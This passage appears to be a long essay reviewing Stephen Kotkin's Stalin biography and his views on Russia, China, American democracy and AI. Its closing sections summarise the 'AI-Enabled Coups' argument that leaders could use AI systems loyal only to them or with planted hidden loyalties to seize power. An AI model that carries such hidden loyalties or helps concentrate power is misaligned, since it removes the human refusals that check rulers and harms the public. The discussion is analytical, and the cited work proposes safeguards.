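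In *The Independent*, Edward Wilson called this what-if history and thought it marred an otherwise excellent book. But anyone who says that Stalin caused collectivization is already claiming that it would not have happened without him, and Kotkin at least says what he thinks would have happened instead. His argument is convincing about the scale and persistence of the violence but weaker on the alternative. He holds that markets are compatible with rapid industrialization, which may be true, but by his own account the Bolsheviks detested markets, so a Soviet Union without Stalin might have turned to another form of coercion.

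### Lenin's Testament

The document that called for Stalin's removal, known as Lenin's Testament, consists of notes dated from late December 1922 to early January 1923, when Lenin was partly paralysed and could dictate to his secretaries for only a few minutes at a time. One note assesses six leading Bolsheviks and expresses doubt that Stalin will always use his "boundless power" with enough caution. An addendum describes him as too rude for the post of general secretary and proposes that the comrades find a way to replace him. Party delegates heard the notes in May 1924, after Lenin's death, but Stalin kept his post.

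Historians had almost universally accepted the notes as Lenin's. Kotkin writes that nobody has proved this, and thinks Lenin may not have dictated them. No shorthand originals survive, the typed copies carry no initials, and Lenin's office did not log them in the usual way. Kotkin doubts that Lenin could have produced anything so detailed just after suffering further strokes. He also finds it suspicious that notes supposedly composed months before the party congress of April 1923 fit its debates so well. He suggests that Lenin's wife, Nadezhda Krupskaya, may have written them, believing she knew her husband's wishes. He is more definite about a companion memorandum that attacks Stalin's bullying of Georgia, calling it "a blatant forgery".

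Richard Pipes, the Harvard historian of the Russian Revolution, praised the biography in The New York Review of Books in November 2014 as likely to last, but called its treatment of the Testament eccentric. He noted that the official edition of Lenin's *Collected Works* includes the documents, and that Lenin's sister reported remarks by her brother that support some of what they say. Above all, Stalin had every reason to denounce the Testament as a forgery and never did. He called it "the known letter of comrade Lenin" and admitted that he was rude. The Russian historian Oleg Khlevniuk, whose own biography of Stalin came out in 2015, also has "no question" that Lenin moved against Stalin in his last active weeks. He asks why, if the notes were forged, so cunning a conspirator as Stalin fell victim to them and no leading Bolshevik challenged them in the 1920s.

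The Testament's inclusion in Lenin's *Collected Works* is weak evidence that he dictated it, because Soviet editors added it only after Khrushchev had denounced Stalin, when the party wanted Lenin on its side. Stalin's failure to call it a forgery is much better evidence. Even in October 1927, when he had all but beaten his rivals, he quoted the letter to the Central Committee as Lenin's. Kotkin could reply that accusing Lenin's widow of forgery was risky in 1924, but it was far less risky by 1927. The argument that Lenin was too ill to dictate the Testament is also weak, because he dictated several articles that same winter and *Pravda* printed some of them.

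Another problem is Kotkin's reliance on one earlier author. David-Fox counted 43 citations in a single chapter to a 2003 book by V. A. Sakharov of Moscow State University, who argued that Krupskaya, Lenin's secretaries and perhaps Trotsky concocted parts of the documents. Kotkin doesn't discuss two severe critiques of Sakharov that a leading Russian journal published in 2005, or Sakharov's evident sympathy for Stalin. This doesn't make Sakharov wrong, and David-Fox says he would need months in the archives to form an informed opinion. David-Fox also points out that Kotkin uses the memoir of Abdurakhman Avtorkhanov, an émigré whose account of Moscow in the 1920s specialists stopped trusting long ago.

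Kotkin has shown that the origin of the notes is poorly documented, but not that anyone other than Lenin wrote them, and Lenin remains much the more likely author. Even so, he may not have wanted to destroy Stalin. Khlevniuk reads the notes as one of Lenin's usual manoeuvres to balance his lieutenants against each other, which became momentous only because Lenin then lost the ability to speak. Little else in the biography depends on the forgery theory. Stalin's resentment came from years of hearing the document used against him, and as David-Fox observes, he would have had more reason to resent it if Lenin really wrote it.

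### Collectivization and the famine

*Waiting for Hitler* (2017) opens with the campaign Stalin had decided on at the end of the previous volume. Kotkin describes it as a gamble that luck saved twice. Peasant resistance delayed the sowing in 1930, but an extra month of spring weather made up for the lost time, and a good harvest in 1933 ended the worst of the hunger. In *Just like that*, her review for the *London Review of Books*, Sheila Fitzpatrick (2018) remarks that Kotkin is more interested in the peasants than in Stalin as a builder of industry.

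Kotkin holds Stalin responsible for the famine because he kept demanding grain after receiving reports that peasants were starving. He does not think Stalin meant to cause the famine or aimed it at a nationality. "There was no 'Ukrainian' famine; the famine was Soviet", he writes. By Fitzpatrick's figures, about 3.5 million people died in Ukraine out of 33 million, and up to 1.4 million in Kazakhstan out of 6.5 million, which makes the Kazakh death rate roughly twice the Ukrainian one. In Kazakhstan the state was also forcing nomads to settle, but Kotkin does not think it was trying to exterminate them.

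Applebaum reached a different conclusion in *Red Famine*, published the same month. She accepts that hunger spread across the Soviet Union, but argues that in the autumn of 1932 Stalin deliberately made it deadlier in Ukraine. Officials there blacklisted villages that had not delivered their grain and cut off their supplies. In January 1933 Stalin and his premier, Vyacheslav Molotov, ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the largely Ukrainian Kuban region in search of food. The party meanwhile arrested Ukrainian intellectuals and officials and reversed its support for the Ukrainian language.

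The Kazakh figures and Stalin's late, grudging cuts to Ukraine's grain quota are strong evidence that he did not create the famine to kill Ukrainians. But they don't refute Applebaum's narrower claim. Stalin could have started the famine through greed for grain and then used it against people he distrusted, and the measures of that winter suggest that he did.

### The Great Terror

After examining in *Magnetic Mountain* what made the Terror possible in a provincial city, Kotkin asks in the biography why Stalin wanted it. By 1936 Stalin faced hardly any open opposition, and the danger of war was no greater than it had been for several years. Yet in the summer of 1937 he extended the arrests from party officials to the general population and gave the police regional quotas for executions. Kotkin concludes that Stalin "just decided, himself", and finds no crisis or factional struggle that forced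 him to do so.

His explanation begins with collectivization, which had appalled many communists. A few had said so, and Kotkin argues that their criticism haunted Stalin, though the peasants' suffering did not, and became the "dark spur" of the later killings. Fitzpatrick considers this plausible but impossible to prove. She is less persuaded by his suggestion that Stalin also wanted to break the will of his closest associates. Most of them survived, and neither Molotov nor the trade minister Anastas Mikoyan seemed broken afterwards. Stalin may also have wanted to replace ageing, poorly educated officials with younger ones trained under Soviet rule, but Kotkin himself points out that Stalin could have just sacked them. Fitzpatrick concludes that Kotkin doesn't really explain the killings, and that nobody else has explained them well.

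In his review of the second volume, which the Sun Journal reprinted from the *Washington Post*, Suny gives Kotkin more credit. He highlights what Kotkin calls the "circular logic" of tyranny, in which a dictator who gains supreme power grows more anxious to keep it and starts removing people who might one day challenge him. Communists made this worse by habitually blaming every disagreement on class enemies. On this account Stalin was calculating rather than mad, and used terror to teach obedience. But the same logic applies to many dictators, and very few of them have killed on this scale. Kotkin attributes the difference to what he calls Stalin's "demonic mind", a phrase that describes the difference but doesn't explain it.

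The purges did not serve Stalin's declared aims. According to Jewish Currents' *How Stalin Built and Buried Communism*, Kotkin records that Stalin killed seven members of the German Communist Party's pre-1933 politburo, while Hitler killed five. The purges also wrecked the Soviet spy network in Europe shortly before Stalin needed it most.

Fitzpatrick thinks Kotkin passes too quickly over the end of the Terror. Late in 1938 Stalin removed Nikolai Yezhov, the head of the secret police, and stopped the mass killings without losing his authority. Kotkin treats this as a simple change of mind, but Fitzpatrick argues that stopping the Terror was politically dangerous and looks easy only because Stalin succeeded.

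### Waiting for Hitler

In August 1939 Stalin signed a non-aggression pact with Germany that divided eastern Europe between the two countries and let Hitler invade Poland without fear of a two-front war. Kotkin presents the pact as a triumph for Stalin, who gained German machine tools, time, and the borderlands Russia had lost after 1917. Kotkin does not believe the two dictators trusted each other. Hitler was driving events, and Stalin hoped to direct his aggression west, toward Britain and France, which hoped to direct it toward the Soviet Union.

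Kotkin nonetheless thinks Stalin handled foreign policy badly. Stalin was so preoccupied with British imperialism that he failed to see how seriously Winston Churchill opposed the Nazis. He assumed that Hitler was a realist like himself and would never fight on two fronts. He dismissed as disinformation the many reports in the spring of 1941 that Germany was about to attack. Kotkin thinks Stalin expected a war eventually and was unsure only whether it would come that year.

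Kotkin's view of Finland is the most unusual part of this account. The Soviet Union attacked Finland in November 1939, after the Finns refused to give up territory near Leningrad. Kotkin says the Finns were morally right but geopolitically wrong, and could have avoided the war by bargaining, because Stalin's aims were limited. Fitzpatrick finds this reading fresh, but it depends on a guess about what Stalin would have done if the Finns had given way. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases that autumn, and Stalin annexed all three the next summer.

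### Explaining the man

*How Stalin Became Stalinist* (2017), the title of Keith Gessen's *New Yorker* essay on the second volume, fairly describes the problem Kotkin set himself. In 1927 Stalin did not seem a sociopath to the people who worked with him, but by 1937 he was signing lists of people to be shot. Kotkin argues that absolute power corrupted and reshaped him. Fitzpatrick calls this explanation "uncharacteristically anodyne" and feels that the inner man is still hidden after more than a thousand pages.

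Kotkin tells the story almost day by day, moving from a Politburo quarrel to a battle in China to a letter from Stalin's wife, so the reader sees what Stalin was dealing with at the time. Suny found this exhilarating but complained of "mental whiplash", and valued the places where Kotkin stops to interpret. Donald Rayfield is harsher in *A Dictator’s Progress*, arguing that recent biographers cover the same ground in two or three hundred pages and that new research accounts for only part of the length of Kotkin's book.

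Suny's own biography, *Stalin: Passage to Revolution* (2020), ends in 1917 and covers the years Kotkin hurries through. In 2014 Suny had complained that Kotkin shows too little of how Stalin's early life as a writer and outlaw affected him later. His book follows Stalin from romantic poetry and Georgian nationalism to Marxism, and through the strikes, robberies and police informers of the Caucasian underground. Like Kotkin, he explains Stalin through politics rather than childhood beatings, but he thinks much of Stalin's hardening took place before he held any office. Jacobin's *The Man Who Would Be Stalin* (2021) objects that Suny makes the move to Marxism seem like the obvious step, although rival forms of peasant socialism were also available.

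Suny's and Kotkin's accounts are partly compatible. The underground could have taught Stalin suspicion and made violence ordinary to him, and high office could have given him the means and a stronger motive. But if Suny is right about the early years, Kotkin places too much of the change after 1922.

### The third volume

The last volume, *Totalitarian Superpower*, was still forthcoming at the start of 2026, according to the January/February issue of *Foreign Affairs*. In January 2015 Kotkin called it *The Mao Eclipse*, with Mao as Stalin's foil, as Trotsky and Hitler are in the earlier volumes. *Blood Soaked Monster*, a 2018 review in the *Claremont Review of Books*, gave late 2019 as the expected publication date, but in November 2024 Kotkin still thought he was several years from finishing.

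## What does he say about today's authoritarian states, great-power rivalry and AI?

Kotkin has commented on contemporary Russia since the 1990s, but his audience grew sharply after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Two weeks into the war, The New Yorker published *The Weakness of the Despot*, a long interview with him by its editor, David Remnick. He went on to give more interviews, write essays for Foreign Affairs and appear on podcasts that ran for hours. Remnick interviewed him on the radio again in March 2025, for WNYC Studios' *What Trump Has Got Wrong—and Right—About the War in Ukraine*. By then the two had been talking about Russia for more than thirty years.

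### The war in Ukraine

In the 2022 interview Kotkin rejected the argument that NATO had provoked the war by expanding eastward. Russia had an autocrat, political repression and a militarised foreign policy in the nineteenth century, long before NATO existed. He sees a recurring pattern in which Russian rulers believe their country has a special mission, lack the means to match the West, and try to close the gap by building a strong state that turns into one man's rule. Finland's experience partly supports his view. When it joined NATO in April 2023, it more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, yet Moscow kept moving troops away from that border to fight in Ukraine. But Ukraine matters to Moscow in ways that Finland does not, and a centuries-old pattern can't explain why the invasion came in 2022.

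Kotkin also said that Russia lacked the soldiers and administrators to occupy Ukraine, even if it took Kyiv. Events supported this assessment. Russian troops withdrew from around Kyiv within weeks, and by the end of the year they had lost most of the Kharkiv region and the city of Kherson.

A year later, in *How the War in Ukraine Ends*, he argued that Ukraine should stop defining victory as the recovery of all its territory. He proposed an armistice that did not recognise Russia's conquests, after which Ukraine could rebuild and join the European Union, much as South Korea prospered after its 1953 armistice. Ukraine's counteroffensive failed that summer, which strengthened his case, and the EU opened membership talks in 2024. But an armistice needed Putin's consent, and almost four years into the war Russia was still fighting. Ukraine has also had nothing comparable to the American troops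 stationed in South Korea since 1953.

Russia came closest to a political bank run like those of 1989 in June 2023, when Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the mercenary company Wagner, seized an army headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow. Few soldiers or policemen tried to stop him, and few joined him. He called off the march within a day and died in a plane crash two months later. Kotkin's idea helps explain why so many officials stood aside, but nobody could have used it to predict that the run would stop. His *The Five Futures of Russia* (2024) describes five possibilities rather than making a single forecast: Russia could become a law-governed state like France, stay nationalist but retrench, become a vassal of China, turn into an isolated fortress like North Korea, or fall into chaos.

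### Five dimensions of authoritarian rule

Kotkin gives his fullest account of authoritarian regimes in *The Weakness of the Strongmen* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs. He defines authoritarianism as government with weak or almost no institutional limits on the executive. Political scientists have spent decades sorting these governments into types. Juan Linz, for example, argued in 1963 that Franco's regime was neither democratic nor totalitarian and tolerated a limited pluralism, and he was still revising his categories in 2000. Kotkin thinks typologies give policymakers little to act on, so he examines five dimensions that all these regimes share and how outsiders could put pressure on each.

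Every authoritarian regime needs police and soldiers who will act against its own citizens. These men can also remove the ruler, so rulers give their agencies overlapping powers and let them fight one another. Putin keeps his bodyguards separate from the other security services, as Stalin did. Kotkin sees a weakness in officials who resent cronies taking the spoils and think the ruler is harming the country. He wants Western governments to publicise these divisions relentlessly, though he warns that naming individuals could get them imprisoned or killed.

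**Cash flow.** Taxes make a government depend on its people, so authoritarian rulers prefer other income. Oil and gas are the best source, though North Korea has also counterfeited dollars, hacked cryptocurrency exchanges and hired out soldiers. By Kotkin's figures, China, India and Turkey have bought nearly $400 billion of Russian oil since 2023, and oil and gas have covered as much as a quarter of the cost of the war. Because oil earns nothing until it reaches a buyer, he proposes sanctioning the refineries that take it, detaining the decrepit tankers Russia uses to evade a price cap, and using cyberattacks to interrupt its pipelines temporarily. China relies more on taxes, but its exports of finished goods equal roughly 20 percent of its GDP. Kotkin thinks a broad coalition could restrict those exports with tariffs if its members also rebuilt their own industries.

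Because censorship alone does not keep people loyal, authoritarian regimes also tell them stories about a great past, the enemies who ruined it and the leader who will restore it. People accept these stories because they are partly true. China and Russia were great empires, and foreign powers did humiliate China in the nineteenth century. Kotkin would counter them with other history, such as the Communist Party's destruction of Chinese temples and persecution of monks and writers. He also says that the party has killed far more Chinese people than foreign interventions did, which holds only if the count includes the tens of millions who starved under Mao. Spreading this history requires broadcasters and tools for evading censorship. He complains that the Trump administration cut off funding for the broadcasters and that Washington has barely tried to provide the tools.

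A state with **control of life chances** hands out jobs, housing, school places and passports, so it can get people to serve it even if they detest it. Magnitogorsk worked this way in the 1930s, and Kotkin thinks such control can give a regime more power than its police do. He finds fewer weaknesses here than in the other dimensions. The best remedy is a private economy in which people can start a business, change employers or rent a home without the state's favour. His proposals on cash flow can undermine this remedy. He acknowledges that sanctions on Russia drove private firms out of business or under the regime's control, and tariffs severe enough to hurt Beijing's revenue would also hurt China's private exporters.

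**The international environment.** Kotkin thinks the United States has the most leverage here and has wasted much of it. It gave China normal access to its market in 1980 and Russia in 1992. Apple pledged in 2016 to invest $275 billion in China over five years. Even in 2024, European countries spent more on Russian energy than on financial aid to Ukraine. Western governments hoped trade would soften these regimes, just as they believed it had helped transform West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Kotkin thinks these were the wrong precedents for two Eurasian empires with long autocratic traditions. He would now have the United States work with its allies to use access to Western markets and technology as a bargaining tool. But he notes that Washington has turned on those allies, and without them most of his economic measures would fail.

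### No bargain of prosperity for obedience

Kotkin says the Chinese authorities may leave people alone if they keep their doubts to themselves and profess loyalty in public, an arrangement close to what he called "speaking Bolshevik" in Stalin's time. He rejects the view, held by many observers, that Chinese people accept the party's rule in return for rising living standards. He argues that nobody can enforce such a bargain, because the rulers do not resign when growth stops and citizens cannot take them to court.

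Kotkin is right that no contract exists, but people who talk of a bargain usually mean only that a population tolerates a regime more readily while life is improving. He accepts this when he writes that rising incomes can sometimes make unfree people easier to pacify. Prosperity can therefore reduce the force a regime needs, even if the regime can survive without prosperity.

### What China learned from Gorbachev

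Kotkin thinks Xi Jinping refuses to liberalise politically because China's leaders have studied how the Soviet Union ended. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in July 2025, in *Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history*, that once a communist party permits open debate among its members, someone asks for a different party, and the leaders must either suppress the debate or lose their monopoly on power. Kotkin cites Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Soviet Union under Gorbachev, a case that Chinese officials study at party schools. He thinks China might have tried political reform itself if Gorbachev had not gone first.

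China's Communist Party keeps changing direction on economic policy. Private business creates jobs, but also rich and independent people such as Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. When the party restrains them, growth suffers.

The Hungarian and Czechoslovak cases are weaker evidence than the Soviet one, because Soviet troops crushed both experiments before their outcome was clear. Taiwan's Kuomintang, an anti-communist party organised on Leninist lines, gave up its monopoly on power in the late 1980s and then won the island's first direct presidential election in 1996. It could campaign on a thriving market economy, which Gorbachev lacked. The example supports Kotkin's view that a monopoly cannot be partial, but it also shows that a ruling party can survive giving one up.

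### Cold war instead of hot war

Kotkin does not want the United States to overthrow these regimes. It can topple weak ones, but it has repeatedly failed to replace them with anything better, and an attempt on Russia or China would risk nuclear war. He wants to make their rulers less confident of surviving, so that they concentrate on problems at home and take fewer risks abroad. He calls this "cold war instead of hot war", meaning constant competition with occasional cooperation. The United States would build leverage to negotiate terms on which it and China can share the planet. He told Patel that the Second World War killed at least 55 million people and that a third world war would kill several times as many. If the great powers can avoid that war, he expects free societies to win in the long run because their system is better.

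The superpowers avoided fighting each other directly in the first Cold War, but millions died in Korea and Indochina. Kotkin's policy also assumes that a frightened ruler becomes more cautious, and his own biography of Stalin gives reasons to doubt this, such as the regime's "structural paranoia" and the attack on Finland. If Western governments tried to divide Putin from his officials, he might purge the officials or look for a success abroad. Kotkin does not explain how those governments could tell whether their pressure was restraining a ruler or provoking him.

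### Is the United States becoming authoritarian?

This strategy depends on American leadership, so Kotkin considers what President Trump's second term has done to the United States. He is scathing about Trump's vindictive prosecutions, invented emergencies, political purges and self-dealing. But he thinks earlier presidents would recognise the powers Trump abuses, including executive orders, pardons and the withholding of money that Congress has voted. He blames Congress for not restraining the use of these powers.

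He then applies his five dimensions to the United States, which he says has no real coercive apparatus, depends on taxpayers for revenue, cannot impose one national story and has little control over people's life chances. Competition with China has led the country to copy some of Beijing's trade practices, but he does not expect these to destroy the open American model. He concludes that Trump has not put the country on an irreversible slide to authoritarianism, and he worries more about public debt, poor government performance and the loss of trust in institutions. He discussed his reasons for optimism again in early 2026 on the podcast *How Evil Regimes Cling to Power (w/ Stephen Kotkin)*.

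In the same issue of Foreign Affairs, the political scientists Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026) argue in *The Price of American Authoritarianism* that the United States ceased to be a full democracy in 2025. They call the new system competitive authoritarianism, in which parties compete in real elections but the government uses the state to punish critics and tilt the contest. Much of their evidence concerns things that Kotkin's checklist treats as sound. They describe Immigration and Customs Enforcement as a poorly regulated paramilitary force, and list investigations of Trump's opponents for petty offences, frozen university research money and news organisations bought by his allies. Fear has also changed how law firms behave. Large, top-tier firms represented the plaintiffs in roughly 75 percent of lawsuits against Trump's executive orders in his first term, but only 15 percent of such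 plaintiffs in 2025. They also reject the comparison with earlier presidents, because George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Joe Biden did not turn the FBI or the Justice Department on their critics in this way.

The two articles agree that the damage is reversible and differ mainly over what counts as authoritarian. Kotkin based his dimensions on states such as Russia and China, where the ruler does not risk losing an election. Viktor Orbán's Hungary had no oil wealth and no vast secret police, and Kotkin's dimensions would have left out much of what Orbán did with courts, contracts and newspapers.

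In October 2026, Levitsky and Way, in *Competitive Authoritarianism in America*, scored the United States on eleven criteria from their earlier study of 35 regimes. They found it comparable to Orbán's Hungary but thought the new regime was unlikely to last. The following month the Democrats won both houses of Congress, flipping seven Republican-held Senate seats and winning about 255 seats in the House (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). Kotkin's confidence in American resilience looks more justified after that result, but the result is also consistent with Levitsky and Way's argument, since they had written that oppositions do win unfair elections. Their account of how the administration behaved in 2025 is more accurate than Kotkin's, though his forecast that it could not entrench itself has held so far.

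### Importing AI without the politics

Kotkin's remarks on AI, mostly from the Patel interview, are about what dictatorships hope to gain from it. He does not appear to have taken a public position on AI safety or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend.

He mentions AI alongside tanks and aircraft, as something an authoritarian state needs to compete with its rivals. To get it, the state must train engineers, but their education also exposes them to ideas about property rights, free speech and the separation of powers. Tsarist Russia faced the same dilemma. It needed graduates but was so afraid of their politics that it allowed no university in the Caucasus.

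Patel doubted that such competition still drives countries forward, since nobody thinks Germany would take over France if French AI fell behind. Kotkin replied that if France lost, its government might fall but its constitution would survive, whereas failure against foreign rivals threatens an autocrat's whole system.

Rulers can live with this dilemma for a long time. China has trained huge numbers of engineers since the 1980s without losing political control, and it supervises what their systems produce. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that major Chinese platforms have had to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the state since 2022. Later rules require identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions in generative AI.

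### Soviet computers and Chinese AI

Kotkin compares Beijing's hopes for AI with late Soviet hopes for computers. In 1965 Moscow tried some market incentives, with poor results. The Prague Spring of 1968 then frightened Soviet leaders away from political reform. Computers seemed to offer a way to make planning efficient without threatening the party's power. He thinks China's leaders feel a similar temptation, and also hope that technology will help with an ageing population and let the police spot trouble before it starts. Kotkin points out that computers did not rescue the Soviet system, though he admits that there are very few cases to judge from.

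The Soviet case is weaker than he suggests, because the most ambitious scheme was never properly tried. Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist in Kyiv, designed a national network to manage the planned economy. Ministries fought over control of it, and in 1970 the Politburo refused to fund it in full, as Benjamin Peters recounts in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). This is little evidence of what computers could have done for planning, but it shows how officials can obstruct a system that threatens their power. Chinese officials have similar motives. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe local authorities who hide or inflate reports of unrest depending on what Beijing wants to hear, and software trained on those reports will reproduce their errors.

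### Can technology replace legitimacy?

Kotkin mainly argues that technology cannot give a regime legitimacy, and that a regime without it can never be secure. An order to shoot passes from the leader through a chain of officers to someone holding a gun, and any of them may refuse. "The repressive apparatus is not a machine. It's not AI", he told Patel. In February 1917, commanders in the Russian capital told soldiers to fire on workers demanding bread. Most of the soldiers were peasants, and many of the workers came from the same kinds of villages. The garrison soon mutinied. Kotkin thinks the same could happen in China, Russia or Iran, as a political bank run that starts inside the security forces.

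Patel objected that harsh crackdowns usually seem to work, and that Stalin had stayed in power by increasing repression. Kotkin answered that Stalin and the tsars are dead and their systems are gone. Repression works, he said, until the people who carry it out decide to stop, and nobody can predict when that will be. He conceded that technology might make China richer and stronger and so strengthen the party's rule for a time, as economic growth had done, but insisted the effect would not be permanent.

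This is difficult to test, because whenever a regime survives, Kotkin can say that the run has not come yet. Iran offers some evidence. In the same interview he said that the Islamic Republic had perhaps 20 percent support and was "on the precipice". In January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that surveillance cameras could not prevent this, and that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, in a crackdown that may have killed more than thirty thousand people. As Kotkin would have expected, technology did not save the regime, but enough men were willing to shoot. Foreign militiamen had no neighbours in the crowd, so a ruler who can bring them in depends less on the loyalty of his own people.

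Anastasopoulos and Lian add a statistical reason to doubt that AI can identify opponents before they act. If ten people in a million are real threats and a system correctly classifies 99 percent of both threats and innocent people, it will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a real threat. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent people but miss more real threats.

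They think that better AI cannot remove this trade-off but could make it much less severe. If the system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, there would be about 100 false alarms instead of 10,000. AI could also do the follow-up work. In Truex's discussion *will ai create permanent dictatorships*, Molly Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, points out that governments can automatically sort information that people used to read. Some rulers also tolerate false alarms, as Stalin did during the Great Terror without losing power.

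Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar challenge Kotkin's premise more directly in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), although they were not replying to him. They argue that people who seize or hold power have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but that sufficiently advanced AI could do their work. A leader might command AI systems loyal only to him, plant hidden loyalties in systems that others trust, or keep the most capable systems for a small group. Far fewer people in the chain of command could then refuse an order.

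Other scholars doubt that machines will replace people so completely. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that even human-level AI would bring a truly post-human bureaucracy. Lian argued in the Journal of Democracy in October 2026 that a regime that sees everything still needs people to enforce its orders, and that those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Both arguments support Kotkin's view for now, and Iran's rulers did need gunmen in January 2026. But Kotkin bases his claim that technology can never make a dictatorship permanent on regimes that had to rely on people, and the claim would no longer follow if Davidson and his co-authors are right about what AI will be able to do. They propose, among other safeguards, building AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, as the Petrograd garrison refused to go on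 shooting in 1917.
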